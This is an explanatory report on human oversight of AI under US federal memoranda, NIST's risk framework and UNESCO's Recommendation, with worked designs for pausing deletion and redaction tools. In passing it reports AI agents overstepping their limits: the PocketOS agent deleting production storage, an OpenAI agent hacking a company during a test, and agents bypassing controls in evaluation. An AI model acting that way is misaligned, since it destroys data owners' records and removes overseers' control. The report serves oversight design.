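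The Blueprint never had legal force. It is no longer on the current White House website but remains on President Biden's archived site. The general federal rules on human oversight of AI now bind only federal agencies, while private organisations can follow a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The rules therefore cover hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not ordinary hospitals.

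### Two memoranda

Parts of the fifth principle became binding on agencies in March 2024. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10. It set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Among other things, agencies had to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight.

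On 3 April 2025, President Trump's OMB director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum keeps many of the same practices but merges the rights and safety categories into one called "high-impact" (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*).

| | Blueprint (2022) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
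|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out in favour of a person | Where appropriate | Where practicable, if the AI affects rights | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Human review afterwards | Yes, and promptly | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Fail-safe | A fallback if the system fails | Required where a person can't step in at once | When practicable and consistent with existing agency practices |
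| Legal force | None | Binds agencies | Binds agencies |

The option to deal with a person from the start has almost disappeared. M-25-21 also expressly creates no rights for the public. A claimant can't use it to demand a human review the way a European can use the GDPR, and has to rely on whatever appeal another law provides.

### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include people's privacy, civil rights, health and safety, and their access to housing, credit, jobs and government services.

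A tool can stay in this class even if a person reviews its output. In the UK, by contrast, the rules on automated decisions don't apply if a person plays a meaningful part in each decision. But a US official who relies mainly on other evidence could argue that the AI's output wasn't a principal basis for the decision.

M-25-21 lists 15 purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact. Several concern public benefits, including deciding whether someone remains eligible, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. An agency can set aside the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the tool doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. The chief AI officer doesn't have to approve this, but can overrule it at any time.

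The memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The memorandum would therefore not cover Robodebt's averaging formula, and the EU's AI Act probably wouldn't either.

The memorandum also notes that AI can cause harm when it "silently declines to take an action". An access tool that drops a request without replying would be an example.

### Oversight, waivers and the duty to discontinue

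Agencies must test a high-impact tool before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight, offer timely human review and appeals when appropriate, and give users and the public a way to comment. A colleague who didn't help develop the tool reviews the impact assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. That official is fully accountable if they also have the authority to reject the tool.

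None of this requires the tool to pause for approval, and an agency could put a person on the loop instead. Vought gives the example in a footnote of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person's approval.

The duty to stop using a tool is firmer. If a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they complied.

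A pilot is one of two ways an agency can keep using a tool that doesn't meet every requirement. The pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt out when possible. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

The other way is a waiver, which only the chief AI officer may grant, in coordination with other officials. The officer must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver with its reasons.

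### A tool that removes names

The Department of Labor lists 28 individual uses of AI in its public inventory and marks only one as high-impact, a tool that removes personal information from text. (The inventory calls AI "SI", for super intelligence, because President Trump ordered agencies to change the term on 29 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies.)

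According to an earlier inventory from the Department of Labor (2025), the tool runs an Amazon program that detects personal information, then uses a second method to look for any remaining names. The tool works on text from "ITA", probably the Injury Tracking Application, through which employers report workplace injuries.

Redaction isn't among the 15 listed purposes, so the tool qualifies only if it meets the general definition. It does if the department relies mainly on the tool's output to decide what it can safely publish, because a missed name could publicly reveal a worker's injury.

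M-25-21 requires suitable oversight for this tool and, when practicable, a fail-safe, but leaves the design to the department. Referring unclear cases to a person would work well. For example, if a report reads "Hunter fell from ladder", the tool can't determine whether Hunter is the worker's name or occupation. It should keep the report unpublished and show the sentence to a clerk, who can check the employer's original form. If nobody decides within two weeks, the department could publish the date and type of injury without the text.

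Holding uncertain reports for a person to check need not take much staff time. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 reports contain one name each and the tool finds 95% of the names. Without a hold, the department would publish the other 100. Suppose instead that the tool held the 1,000 reports it was least sure about, and that these contained 70 of the missed names. A clerk spending a minute on each report could catch those 70 in about 17 hours. The remaining 30 would be in reports the tool did not hold, so the department would also need to check a sample of those.

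An appeal would help much less here. The worker may never learn that the department published the name.

The same inventory marks a tool that matches records of fatal injuries as not high-impact, which seems reasonable if its mistakes affect only a statistical count. Another tool is harder to classify. It reads forms for continuing a benefit, extracts data and identifies the cases that need human review. The department marks it "No", although deciding continued eligibility is one of the 15 presumed purposes. If an examiner decides every case, the label is probably right. But if no one reviews the other forms, the tool's output may well be the principal basis for those decisions.

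### What agencies reported

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 of these uses (12%) as high-impact. It also finds that about seven in ten agencies did not answer the questions about each safeguard.

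Those blanks don't prove that the safeguards are missing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer the questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, and the first public inventories were due in January, before the compliance deadline. Readers can learn little about a hold even from a complete answer, because the question on fail-safes is multiple choice and agencies don't have to describe what the tool does when it fails.

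The news site FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the April deadline and reported uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review wasn't finished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated inventories nor replied.

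Some agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did it for a records management system. The EPA (2025) describes what may be the same system in its strategy, a model that helps staff work out which retention schedule applies to a record. The new label is defensible because staff make the final choice. But a record given the wrong schedule could be deleted years too early, so a hold before deletion would be sensible under either label.

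Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department didn't need a waiver, because it had classed the tool as not high-impact.

### How much to leave to the agency

The government defends discretion by arguing that excessive procedure keeps useful tools out of public services. When the White House (2025) announced the new policy, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for the slow adoption of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also lists a risk-averse culture, staff shortages and low public trust among the obstacles. An agency knows its own work better than OMB does, and giving an office assistant like Copilot the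 same scrutiny as a tool that decides benefit claims would be wasteful. A waiver can be the safer choice when a required approval would delay an emergency response.

Critics say agencies have too much control over whether the rules apply to them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that without these practices some of the riskiest federal tools have no real oversight. He expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach. The phrase "principal basis" also makes the rules easier to avoid, because an agency can describe almost any tool as merely assisting its staff.

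M-25-21 also gives the chief AI officer conflicting duties, since the officer must both promote AI and decide when to waive its safeguards. At the Department of Labor, the same person is also the chief information officer, who has an interest in keeping the department's software running.

So far, reclassifying a tool as not high-impact looks like a bigger loophole than obtaining a waiver. Reclassification removes all the requirements at once, while a waiver removes only particular ones and must be recertified each year. The memorandum gave agencies 365 days to publish their reasons for both kinds of decision, but OMB's later reporting guidance explains only how to report waivers.

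Agencies can reasonably choose which kind of hold a tool needs, since a tool that removes names needs a different one from a benefits tool, but they should have less freedom to decide that a tool needs none. An official outside the office that runs the tool should approve any such decision, and the agency should publish it alongside the inventory. Otherwise the Department of Labor could relabel its redaction tool and keep publishing the same injury reports without any of the required safeguards.

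### Stopping the model behind the tool

M-25-21 leaves each agency to stop its own tools, but in 2026 the government also restricted AI models directly. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July. Any data tool that depended on either model would have stopped too.

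The order was an export-control measure. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, a week earlier, but it supplied no legal basis for the withdrawal. The section Perez quotes expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (advance government approval) for developing new models. The executive order also does not specify who may halt a model already in use. The government can still ask companies to hold back a model, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that summer at its request.

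Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after news that an OpenAI agent had hacked a technology company during a test. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm.

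Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation, and Congress had enacted no such power by early October, when Perez completed his survey. Even if the bill passes, its threshold of catastrophic harm is far higher than the harm from wrongly publishing an injury report or deleting a company database.

In late September, technology executives and administration officials also presented a White House accord on developing super intelligence safely. DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on giving customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on the need for everyone to work together to "win safely". Neither mentioned pausing a system in the quoted remarks.

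## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023, after several drafts and public workshops. The framework covers the design, development, use and evaluation of AI systems in any industry.

The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. Govern covers setting policies and assigning responsibilities. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers responding to the risks found. NIST divides each function into categories, which contain 72 numbered outcomes in total. MANAGE 2.4, for example, is the fourth outcome in the second category of Manage.

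Organisations can choose among the framework's outcomes, which NIST doesn't intend as a checklist. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome, and users can borrow as many or as few as they like.

### Following a hold through the framework

None of the framework's 72 outcomes expressly requires a tool to refuse, pause or refer a decision, so an organisation has to combine several of them to create that requirement.

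Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. Those limits suggest when the tool should refuse, pause or refer a decision to a person. For example, a hospital might record that its matching tool can't tell newborn twins apart until they have first names. Under MAP 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its process for human oversight.

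A referral also needs someone to receive it. GOVERN 2.1 covers making roles and lines of communication clear to everyone, and GOVERN 3.2 covers dividing responsibilities between people and the AI system. Neither requires that reviewers be able to overrule the tool, so the organisation should add this requirement itself.

MEASURE 2.6 is the outcome closest to a hold. Under it, the organisation must demonstrate that the system is safe and "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The organisation therefore needs to test the limits recorded under MAP 2.2. A hold is one way to fail safely, though a tool could also fall back on a simpler method.

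Under MANAGE 2.1, the organisation considers the resources it needs to manage the risks, along with workable alternatives that don't use AI. Under MANAGE 2.4, it needs a way to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that performs in ways inconsistent with its intended use, and people who know they are responsible for doing so. GOVERN 1.7 covers retiring a system without creating new risks. An old login that still works would be such a risk, because an agent could find and use it, as happened at PocketOS.

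MEASURE 2.6 is therefore mainly about the tool holding a decision, while MANAGE 2.4 and GOVERN 1.7 are about people stopping the tool. The outcomes on knowledge limits, roles and oversight support both. MANAGE 2.1, which includes considering alternatives to AI, comes before both because a process without AI may not need the same safeguards.

### What the Playbook suggests

The Playbook's chapter on *Manage*, the framework's fourth function, describes when an organisation may need to take a system out of service, temporarily or permanently. The system may have reached the end of its life, or its risks may exceed what the organisation tolerates. The repairs it needs may be beyond the organisation's capacity or fail to meet legal requirements. Monitoring may also reveal a danger that nobody can fix in time.

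For MANAGE 2.4, NIST suggests that the organisation regularly review its procedures for bypassing the system, including any backup, and the incident thresholds for using them. It also suggests working out what else depends on the system. For example, if a hospital turns off its matching tool, new test results may stop reaching patients' files.

After a stop, the organisation should preserve material for forensic, regulatory and legal review and look for the root cause. It should also set criteria for returning repaired components to service, and retire and preserve any that it can't bring up to standard. These suggestions address restarting and preserving evidence, the gaps Perez found in his survey, but each organisation still has to write its own rules.

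A suggestion under MANAGE 2.2 is more useful for designing a hold. NIST suggests business rules that restrict an AI system's output in certain contexts. A rule that blocks a deletion whenever a closing date is missing would qualify.

### Deleting expired customer records

Suppose an electricity supplier promises to delete former customers' records six years after they close their accounts, unless a complaint or legal claim is still open. A tool goes through the database every night. A fixed rule finds records about to expire, and a language model reads the staff's notes for signs of an open dispute. About 400 records come up each night.

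If a record has no problems, the tool moves it to a locked area, where staff can still restore it, and erases it 30 days later. The tool starts this process a month before the six years are up, so the delay doesn't break the supplier's promise. The supplier could record the following entries.

| Entry | What the supplier writes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge limits | The tool can't date a record without a closing date or see disputes that staff handled only by email | MAP 2.2 |
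| Trigger for one record | The closing date is missing, the notes suggest an open dispute, or the language model gives no answer | MEASURE 2.6 |
| Trigger for the whole run | More than 1,200 records come up in one night | MEASURE 2.6 |
| Safe state | A flagged record stays in the database, locked against use and deletion; if the whole run pauses, the tool moves and erases nothing | MEASURE 2.6 |
| Recipient | The records manager or a named deputy; the legal department if there is a claim | GOVERN 2.1 |
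| Powers | The manager can keep or delete a flagged record; the database administrator can halt the tool but can't approve deletions | GOVERN 3.2 |
| Oversight | The manager decides within ten working days and checks 50 unflagged records a month before the tool erases them | MAP 3.5 |
| Test | The tool flags every one of 360 test records with open disputes, and pauses when staff switch off the language model | MEASURE 2.6 |
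| Alternative without AI | Staff mark a dispute as open or closed in a separate field, and a fixed rule reads it | MANAGE 2.1 |
| Stop and restart | The administrator disables the tool's login if it moves a disputed record; it restarts after staff find the cause and repeat the test | MANAGE 2.4 |
| Retirement | Staff revoke the login, decide the remaining flagged records and keep the log | GOVERN 1.7 |

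The case where the language model gives no answer is easy to overlook. A programmer might write the tool so that it deletes an expired record unless the model reports a dispute. If the model then went offline, the tool would receive no reports and delete every expired record, including disputed ones. Switching off the model during the test would reveal this mistake.

The number of test records also matters. If one expired record in 100 has an open dispute, the tool processes about 120 disputed records a month. Even if the tool flags all 100 disputed records in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean three or four wrongly deleted records a month. If it flags all 360 in a larger test, that upper estimate falls to about one a month.

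The test records also have to resemble real ones, and NIST asks for testing in conditions similar to actual use. If staff write "cust unhappy re final bill, see email", a test of full sentences about formal complaints will be too easy.

Testing the notes won't help with disputes that exist only in emails, because nothing in the record would trigger a hold. If these affect one expired record in 1,000, the manager's monthly sample of 50 would include one roughly every 20 months, and she would notice it only if she also searched the emails. The supplier would do better to have the legal and complaints departments send the tool a list of open cases every night. Writing down a knowledge limit is most useful when it leads to a change like this.

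The entry on alternatives also deserves a careful answer. If staff reliably mark open disputes in the separate field, the language model adds cost but little benefit. If they often forget, the supplier could use both the field and the model, and hold a record when either indicates a dispute.

The 30-day delay gives the administrator time to recover records moved before she stops the run. If the nightly run takes 20 minutes and she needs 10 to disable the login, about 200 records, half the total, will have moved to the locked area, but she can restore them all. Without the delay, those records would be lost and the stop would save only the other half.

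### Who sets the numbers

None of the numbers in the table comes from NIST. The framework has no threshold for starting a hold, no maximum error rate and no rule for deciding when a system is too risky to use. The Playbook says that decision thresholds belong in an organisation's monitoring procedures, but doesn't say what they should be.

Two suppliers could therefore follow the framework and treat the same record differently. Suppose a review costs each of them £5 and always gives the right answer. One supplier puts the harm from wrongly deleting a disputed record at £500, so it refers any record with more than a 1% chance of an open dispute. The other puts the harm at £50, so it refers only records with more than a 10% chance. A record with a 5% chance would get a human review from the first supplier but not the second.

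Outside groups have also wanted more direction. In 2022 the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, responded to a draft of the framework by asking for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system, including how to consider alternatives. The final version raises these questions in MANAGE 1.1 and 2.1, but gives no rule for when not to build or deploy a system. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the privacy group EPIC, set out to turn NIST's suggestions into "more actionable instructions".

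NIST's framework has to work for a hospital, an electricity supplier and a photo app, so NIST expects each organisation to determine and document its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept, and fit its controls to that. A regulator of a single industry can be more specific. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework with illustrative risk tiers and a section on controls with a human in or on the loop.

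This is a good reason for NIST to leave out the numbers, but leaving them out also lets an organisation choose its tolerance after seeing the test results. If the supplier's tool misses 5% of disputes, the team that built it could declare 5% acceptable. The supplier should set the limit before the test, and someone outside the team should approve it. NIST already recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system.

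### Generative AI and agents

NIST added a Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. It identifies risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests ways to manage them under the same four functions. NIST calls the profile cross-sectoral because it covers models and activities common to many industries, such as the use of large language models. The electricity supplier could apply it to the model that reads staff notes, but not to the fixed rule about closing dates, which doesn't use generative AI.

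The profile predates most business use of agents. In February 2026 NIST launched a programme for agents, described in *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The programme supports voluntary standards led by industry, open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked for information on securing agents and invited organisations to sessions on particular sectors.

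*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the same month, is the part most relevant to holds. It proposes a project on how organisations can identify agents and control what they may do. The possible arrangements range from a person approving an action to an agent acting on its own.

One question is how to connect an agent's identity with a person's, so that a system can verify human approval. If a supplier's agent uses a records manager's login, the log will show that she deleted a record even if she never saw the request. If the agent has its own identity, the log can show which agent requested the deletion and which person approved it.

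Booth and colleagues also ask how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. In a comment, the identity company SpruceID proposed that an agent needing more access should send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent, and that the request should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the task. A request to delete a table, for example, would need to state whose records the table holds, how many there are, why the agent wants to delete them and whether anyone can restore them. If the deletion is irreversible, a person should be the one to approve it.

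*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November 2026, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* had summarised the comments, but NIST was still taking feedback on the project's scope and value. The project aims to produce a practical guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products. At first the guide would cover only agents inside an organisation, not external agents from untrusted sources.

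NIST is also working on how to respond when an AI system fails. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and that some warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. The PocketOS deletion was a failure of this kind.

Later that year, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents bypass controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are for developers of the most advanced models, but a company could sensibly apply the same rule before restarting its own deletion tool.

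### A revision, but no draft yet

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) reports that NIST is removing certain language but keeping the four functions. Despite the title, RiskTemplate says NIST had not released version 1.1 by March 2026. NIST still described the revision as in progress on its website at the end of August, and it appears not to have published a draft by late November.

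Some compliance firms give the impression that the framework has already been revised. I.S. Partners, for instance, writes about what "the updated guidance" emphasises and why the framework's updates matter. NIST has also issued related documents that could be mistaken for the revised framework. It released a preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025, a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026, and a draft method for evaluating AI systems, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), in August.

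Under the numbering system in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would be version 2.0. NIST plans to update the Playbook after the framework. The electricity supplier can keep using version 1.0 in the meantime, but it should record the wording of each outcome next to its entry, because the revision could change the outcome numbers.

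## UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is mainly for governments, whereas NIST's framework is for organisations that build or use AI. The Recommendation also offers guidance to companies and public bodies. UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture, and its General Conference of member states adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

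Experts from 102 member states met online that spring and summer to negotiate the draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021). The United States, which wasn't a member at the time, attended as an observer. All 193 members then approved the final version, according to UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).

UNESCO's members approved the Recommendation, but it isn't law. UNESCO asks them to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation or other measures. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes it as committing all 194 members to principles that include human oversight. That commitment is political, so someone whose file a tool wrongly deletes would have to rely on national law.

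### Responsibility and control

Under paragraph 35, governments should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility for an AI system to "physical persons or to existing legal entities", such as a company or a public body. Under paragraph 68, they should not give AI systems legal personality. The written "confession" by the agent at PocketOS therefore does not shift responsibility away from the companies involved.

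An organisation can meet paragraph 35 without naming an accountable person. For example, a hospital could accept liability as an institution for everything its matching tool does, even if no staff member had the power to reject a merge.

Under paragraph 36, people may rely on AI because it works well, "but the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". They keep ultimate responsibility, and as a rule they should not leave life and death decisions to AI.

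A hospital can therefore let its tool link records automatically, as long as someone has decided to allow this and set limits. At PocketOS, nobody chose to let an agent delete production storage.

### Why 99.9% isn't enough

Paragraph 26 is the most useful one for designing a hold. However confident the tool is, "final human determination should apply" if a decision's effects are understood to be irreversible or difficult to reverse, or if the decision may involve life and death.

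Suppose a county record office holds 400 recorded interviews with former shipyard workers. A storage-clearing tool compares the files with a nearby university's collection, finds with 99.9% confidence that the university has identical copies, and is about to permanently delete the office's set. The table compares paragraph 26 with a rule that refers a decision to a person only when the tool is less than 99% confident.

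| Planned action | Confidence | Rule based on uncertainty | Rule based on irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the interviews to cheaper storage | 99.9% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Move the interviews to cheaper storage | 90% | Refer | Go ahead |
| Delete the interviews permanently | 99.9% | Go ahead | Refer |
| Delete the interviews permanently | 90% | Refer | Refer |

The two rules give different results in the middle rows. If the tool moves the interviews by mistake, somebody can move them back in an afternoon, so a referral may not be worth the trouble, but a mistaken deletion is permanent.

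A rule that weighs costs, like the one for uncertain record matches, could also refer the deletion to a person, but the office would have to put a price on the interviews, which the irreversibility test doesn't require. If an archivist's review costs £100 and always gives the right answer, a 0.1% chance of error justifies the review once the interviews are worth more than £100,000. Nobody knows what they are worth, since some of the workers may have died and the historian who most needs the recordings may not have been born yet.

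The 99.9% is also only the probability that the university has the same files today. It doesn't cover whether the university will keep them, or whether the office promised the workers to preserve their interviews. If the university runs a similar tool, that tool could find the office's set and delete the university's own on the same night, and the interviews would be lost even though both tools had correctly identified duplicates.

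The figure is also hard to verify. To be reasonably sure that a tool errs no more than once in 1,000 cases, the office would need about 3,000 test cases without an error. If the estimate is too optimistic, the office may not find out in real use, because a wrong deletion can destroy the file that would have revealed the mistake.

An archivist can help even if she is less accurate than the tool. Suppose she would wrongly approve one in ten of the tool's mistaken deletions, and her errors are independent of the tool's. If the office deletes only when both agree, the risk falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. She will sometimes keep recordings that the office could safely have deleted, but the office can delete those later. This works only if she checks the university's plans and the promises to the workers, because she would learn nothing new from the score alone.

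### Too broad and too narrow

Read strictly, paragraph 26 covers far too much, because it would require a person to make every irreversible decision. Web servers permanently delete thousands of temporary files an hour, too many for a person to approve. Disclosing data is also irreversible, so a person would have to decide every routine request for research data, including those that an access tool handles well.

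Paragraph 36 allows people to cede control in limited contexts. For example, an archivist could sign a rule that lets the tool delete temporary copies after 30 days. UNESCO doesn't specify whether such a rule counts as "final human determination" or whether a person must decide each case. It seems reasonable to accept a general rule for files that somebody can recreate and require an individual decision for unique ones.

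Keeping data can also do harm that nobody can undo, for example if the record office keeps medical files it should have deleted and a thief copies them.

In other respects the test is too narrow. Global Partners Digital (2021), which commented on the text shortly before its adoption, found the wording on human oversight too weak. It wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious implications for human rights.

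Robodebt supports this criticism. A government can cancel a debt and refund the money, as Australia eventually did, so an official could have argued that the demands were reversible. That argument would not have helped people whose tax refunds the agency had already taken. The wording that Global Partners Digital wanted would clearly require a person to decide when an AI system raises a debt, because a debt has legal effects. It might still not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula, since UNESCO describes AI as technology with a capacity to learn and perform cognitive tasks.

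UNESCO already goes further in healthcare. Under paragraph 123, people should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, even if it could be reversed.

### The chapter on data policy

The Recommendation has a chapter on data, paragraphs 71 to 77, but it doesn't connect human oversight to individual decisions about data. UNESCO asks governments to evaluate the quality of training data, protect sensitive records and let people access and erase their personal data. It also encourages open data and sharing between companies and researchers.

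Two paragraphs mention oversight. Paragraph 73 asks for "effective independent oversight" as part of data governance, which suggests a body such as a data protection regulator. Paragraph 76 asks governments to be vigilant in overseeing how people collect and use datasets. Neither requires a person to approve a merge, a release or a deletion.

A lawyer could still make the connection from other paragraphs. Under paragraph 32, organisations should collect, use, share, archive and delete data for AI systems in line with the Recommendation's principles. Paragraph 26 is one of those principles, and under paragraph 140 readers should treat the text as a whole. On that reading, a person should make the final decision before an AI system permanently deletes a unique archive or publishes sensitive records. But a data manager who reads only the data chapter would miss this.

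### The OECD's approach

The OECD's AI Principles are also non-binding. Principle 1.4 provides for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission AI systems safely. These mechanisms stop a system at a later stage than paragraph 26 of UNESCO's Recommendation, under which a person should decide before anything happens.

Principle 1.4 would do little for the shipyard interviews. Once they are gone, overriding the tool cannot bring them back, and repairing it protects only later archives. The principle suits Robodebt much better, because the agency needed to shut down a faulty method rather than have officers approve its results one by one.

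An organisation needs both kinds of protection. If the record office finds that its tool misidentifies duplicates, the office should cancel the queued deletions and revoke the tool's login.

### Assessing a system

UNESCO has published two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice, one for judging a particular AI system and one for judging how prepared a country is.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. They can send some of the questions to bidders. UNESCO encourages officials to publish the answers and revisit them once the system is in use.

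The officials first consider whether they could reach the same goal without an algorithm, and whether the expected effects are irreversible. They also record whether the system can make decisions that affect people. If it can, they must state whether those decisions receive "meaningful human oversight" before taking effect.

This last question might not cover the record office's tool, because an official could reasonably answer that deleting duplicate files doesn't affect people. The earlier question about irreversible effects should cover it, although UNESCO's examples there are prison sentences and medical treatments.

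The officials then describe each possible harm and score its severity and likelihood separately. Severity covers how serious the harm is, how far it extends and whether anyone could put it right (which UNESCO calls remediability). For the shipyard interviews, likelihood would be "low" and remediability "very low".

The separate scores help because the tool's 99.9% confidence can lower only the likelihood score. UNESCO gives no formula for combining the scores, but it asks officials to prioritize the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy.

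### Assessing a country

The other tool, UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, covers a country's laws, society, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. In a November 2025 submission to a UN commission, UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were carrying out the assessment. UNESCO was also piloting both tools in 18 countries with support from the European Commission.

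More countries have joined since. *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (AI Spectrum India, May 2026) reported the start of Kazakhstan's assessment. The country totals include those that have only begun their assessments, so they measure interest better than results.

Chile was the first country to finish and publish its report, according to indicelatam.cl. According to UNESCO's summary, the assessment found that Chilean ministries had trouble coordinating on data quality and governance, which kept agencies from sharing information quickly and securely. If two ministries hold the same records and neither clearly owns them, a tool can't determine which official to refer a deletion decision to.

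According to the OECD's summary of the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), Cambodia's government was still working on data protection and cybersecurity legislation and on AI ethics guidelines, and had no final national AI strategy.

A readiness assessment can show that a country lacks a data protection law or a competent regulator, but an impact assessment is needed to establish whether a particular agency's deletion tool waits for approval.

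### From a principle to a working hold

A programmer could not build a hold from the Recommendation alone. The table compares the six parts of a hold with UNESCO's text and questionnaire.

| Part of a hold | In the Recommendation | Question in the impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, or a life and death decision | Which extreme cases would justify stopping the system at once? |
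| Safe state | None | None |
| Recipient with authority | A member of staff who can correct a decision after a complaint | Who may override the system? |
| Information passed on | Reasons, for the person affected | Do the people in charge have the expertise to challenge its decisions? |
| Time limit | None | How long will it take to review a complaint and correct a decision? |
| Rule for resuming | None | How will the team make sure the harm doesn't happen again? |

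Critics object that such principles name no trigger, recipient or procedure. They are right about procedure, but slightly unfair to UNESCO on the other two. Irreversibility is a trigger, though a vague one, and paragraph 38 asks for a designated member of staff. However, that person hears from people after a decision, by which time the shipyard interviews would be gone.

Some evidence also suggests that companies don't fill in the details by themselves. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* (2026), a March 2026 report by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation warned that companies were adopting AI faster than they were adding safeguards.

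The usual reply is that the Recommendation is meant to guide national law, which can be more precise. Paragraph 8 lists this as the Recommendation's first objective, and under paragraph 64 governments and international bodies should develop standards with measurable, testable levels of safety. A ten-working-day deadline might suit a record office in one country but be impossible in a country with only a handful of trained archivists. UNESCO reports that in 2024 it helped 60 member states bring the principles into their laws and policies, though this figure counts states that received help, not laws passed.

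The reply is convincing as long as governments turn the Recommendation into specific rules. A national archives law, for example, could forbid public bodies from letting software permanently delete the last known copy of a record until a named archivist has approved it. The software would have to lock the record while the archivist took up to 20 working days to decide. If the archivist had not decided by then, the case would go to the head of the archive and the record would stay locked.
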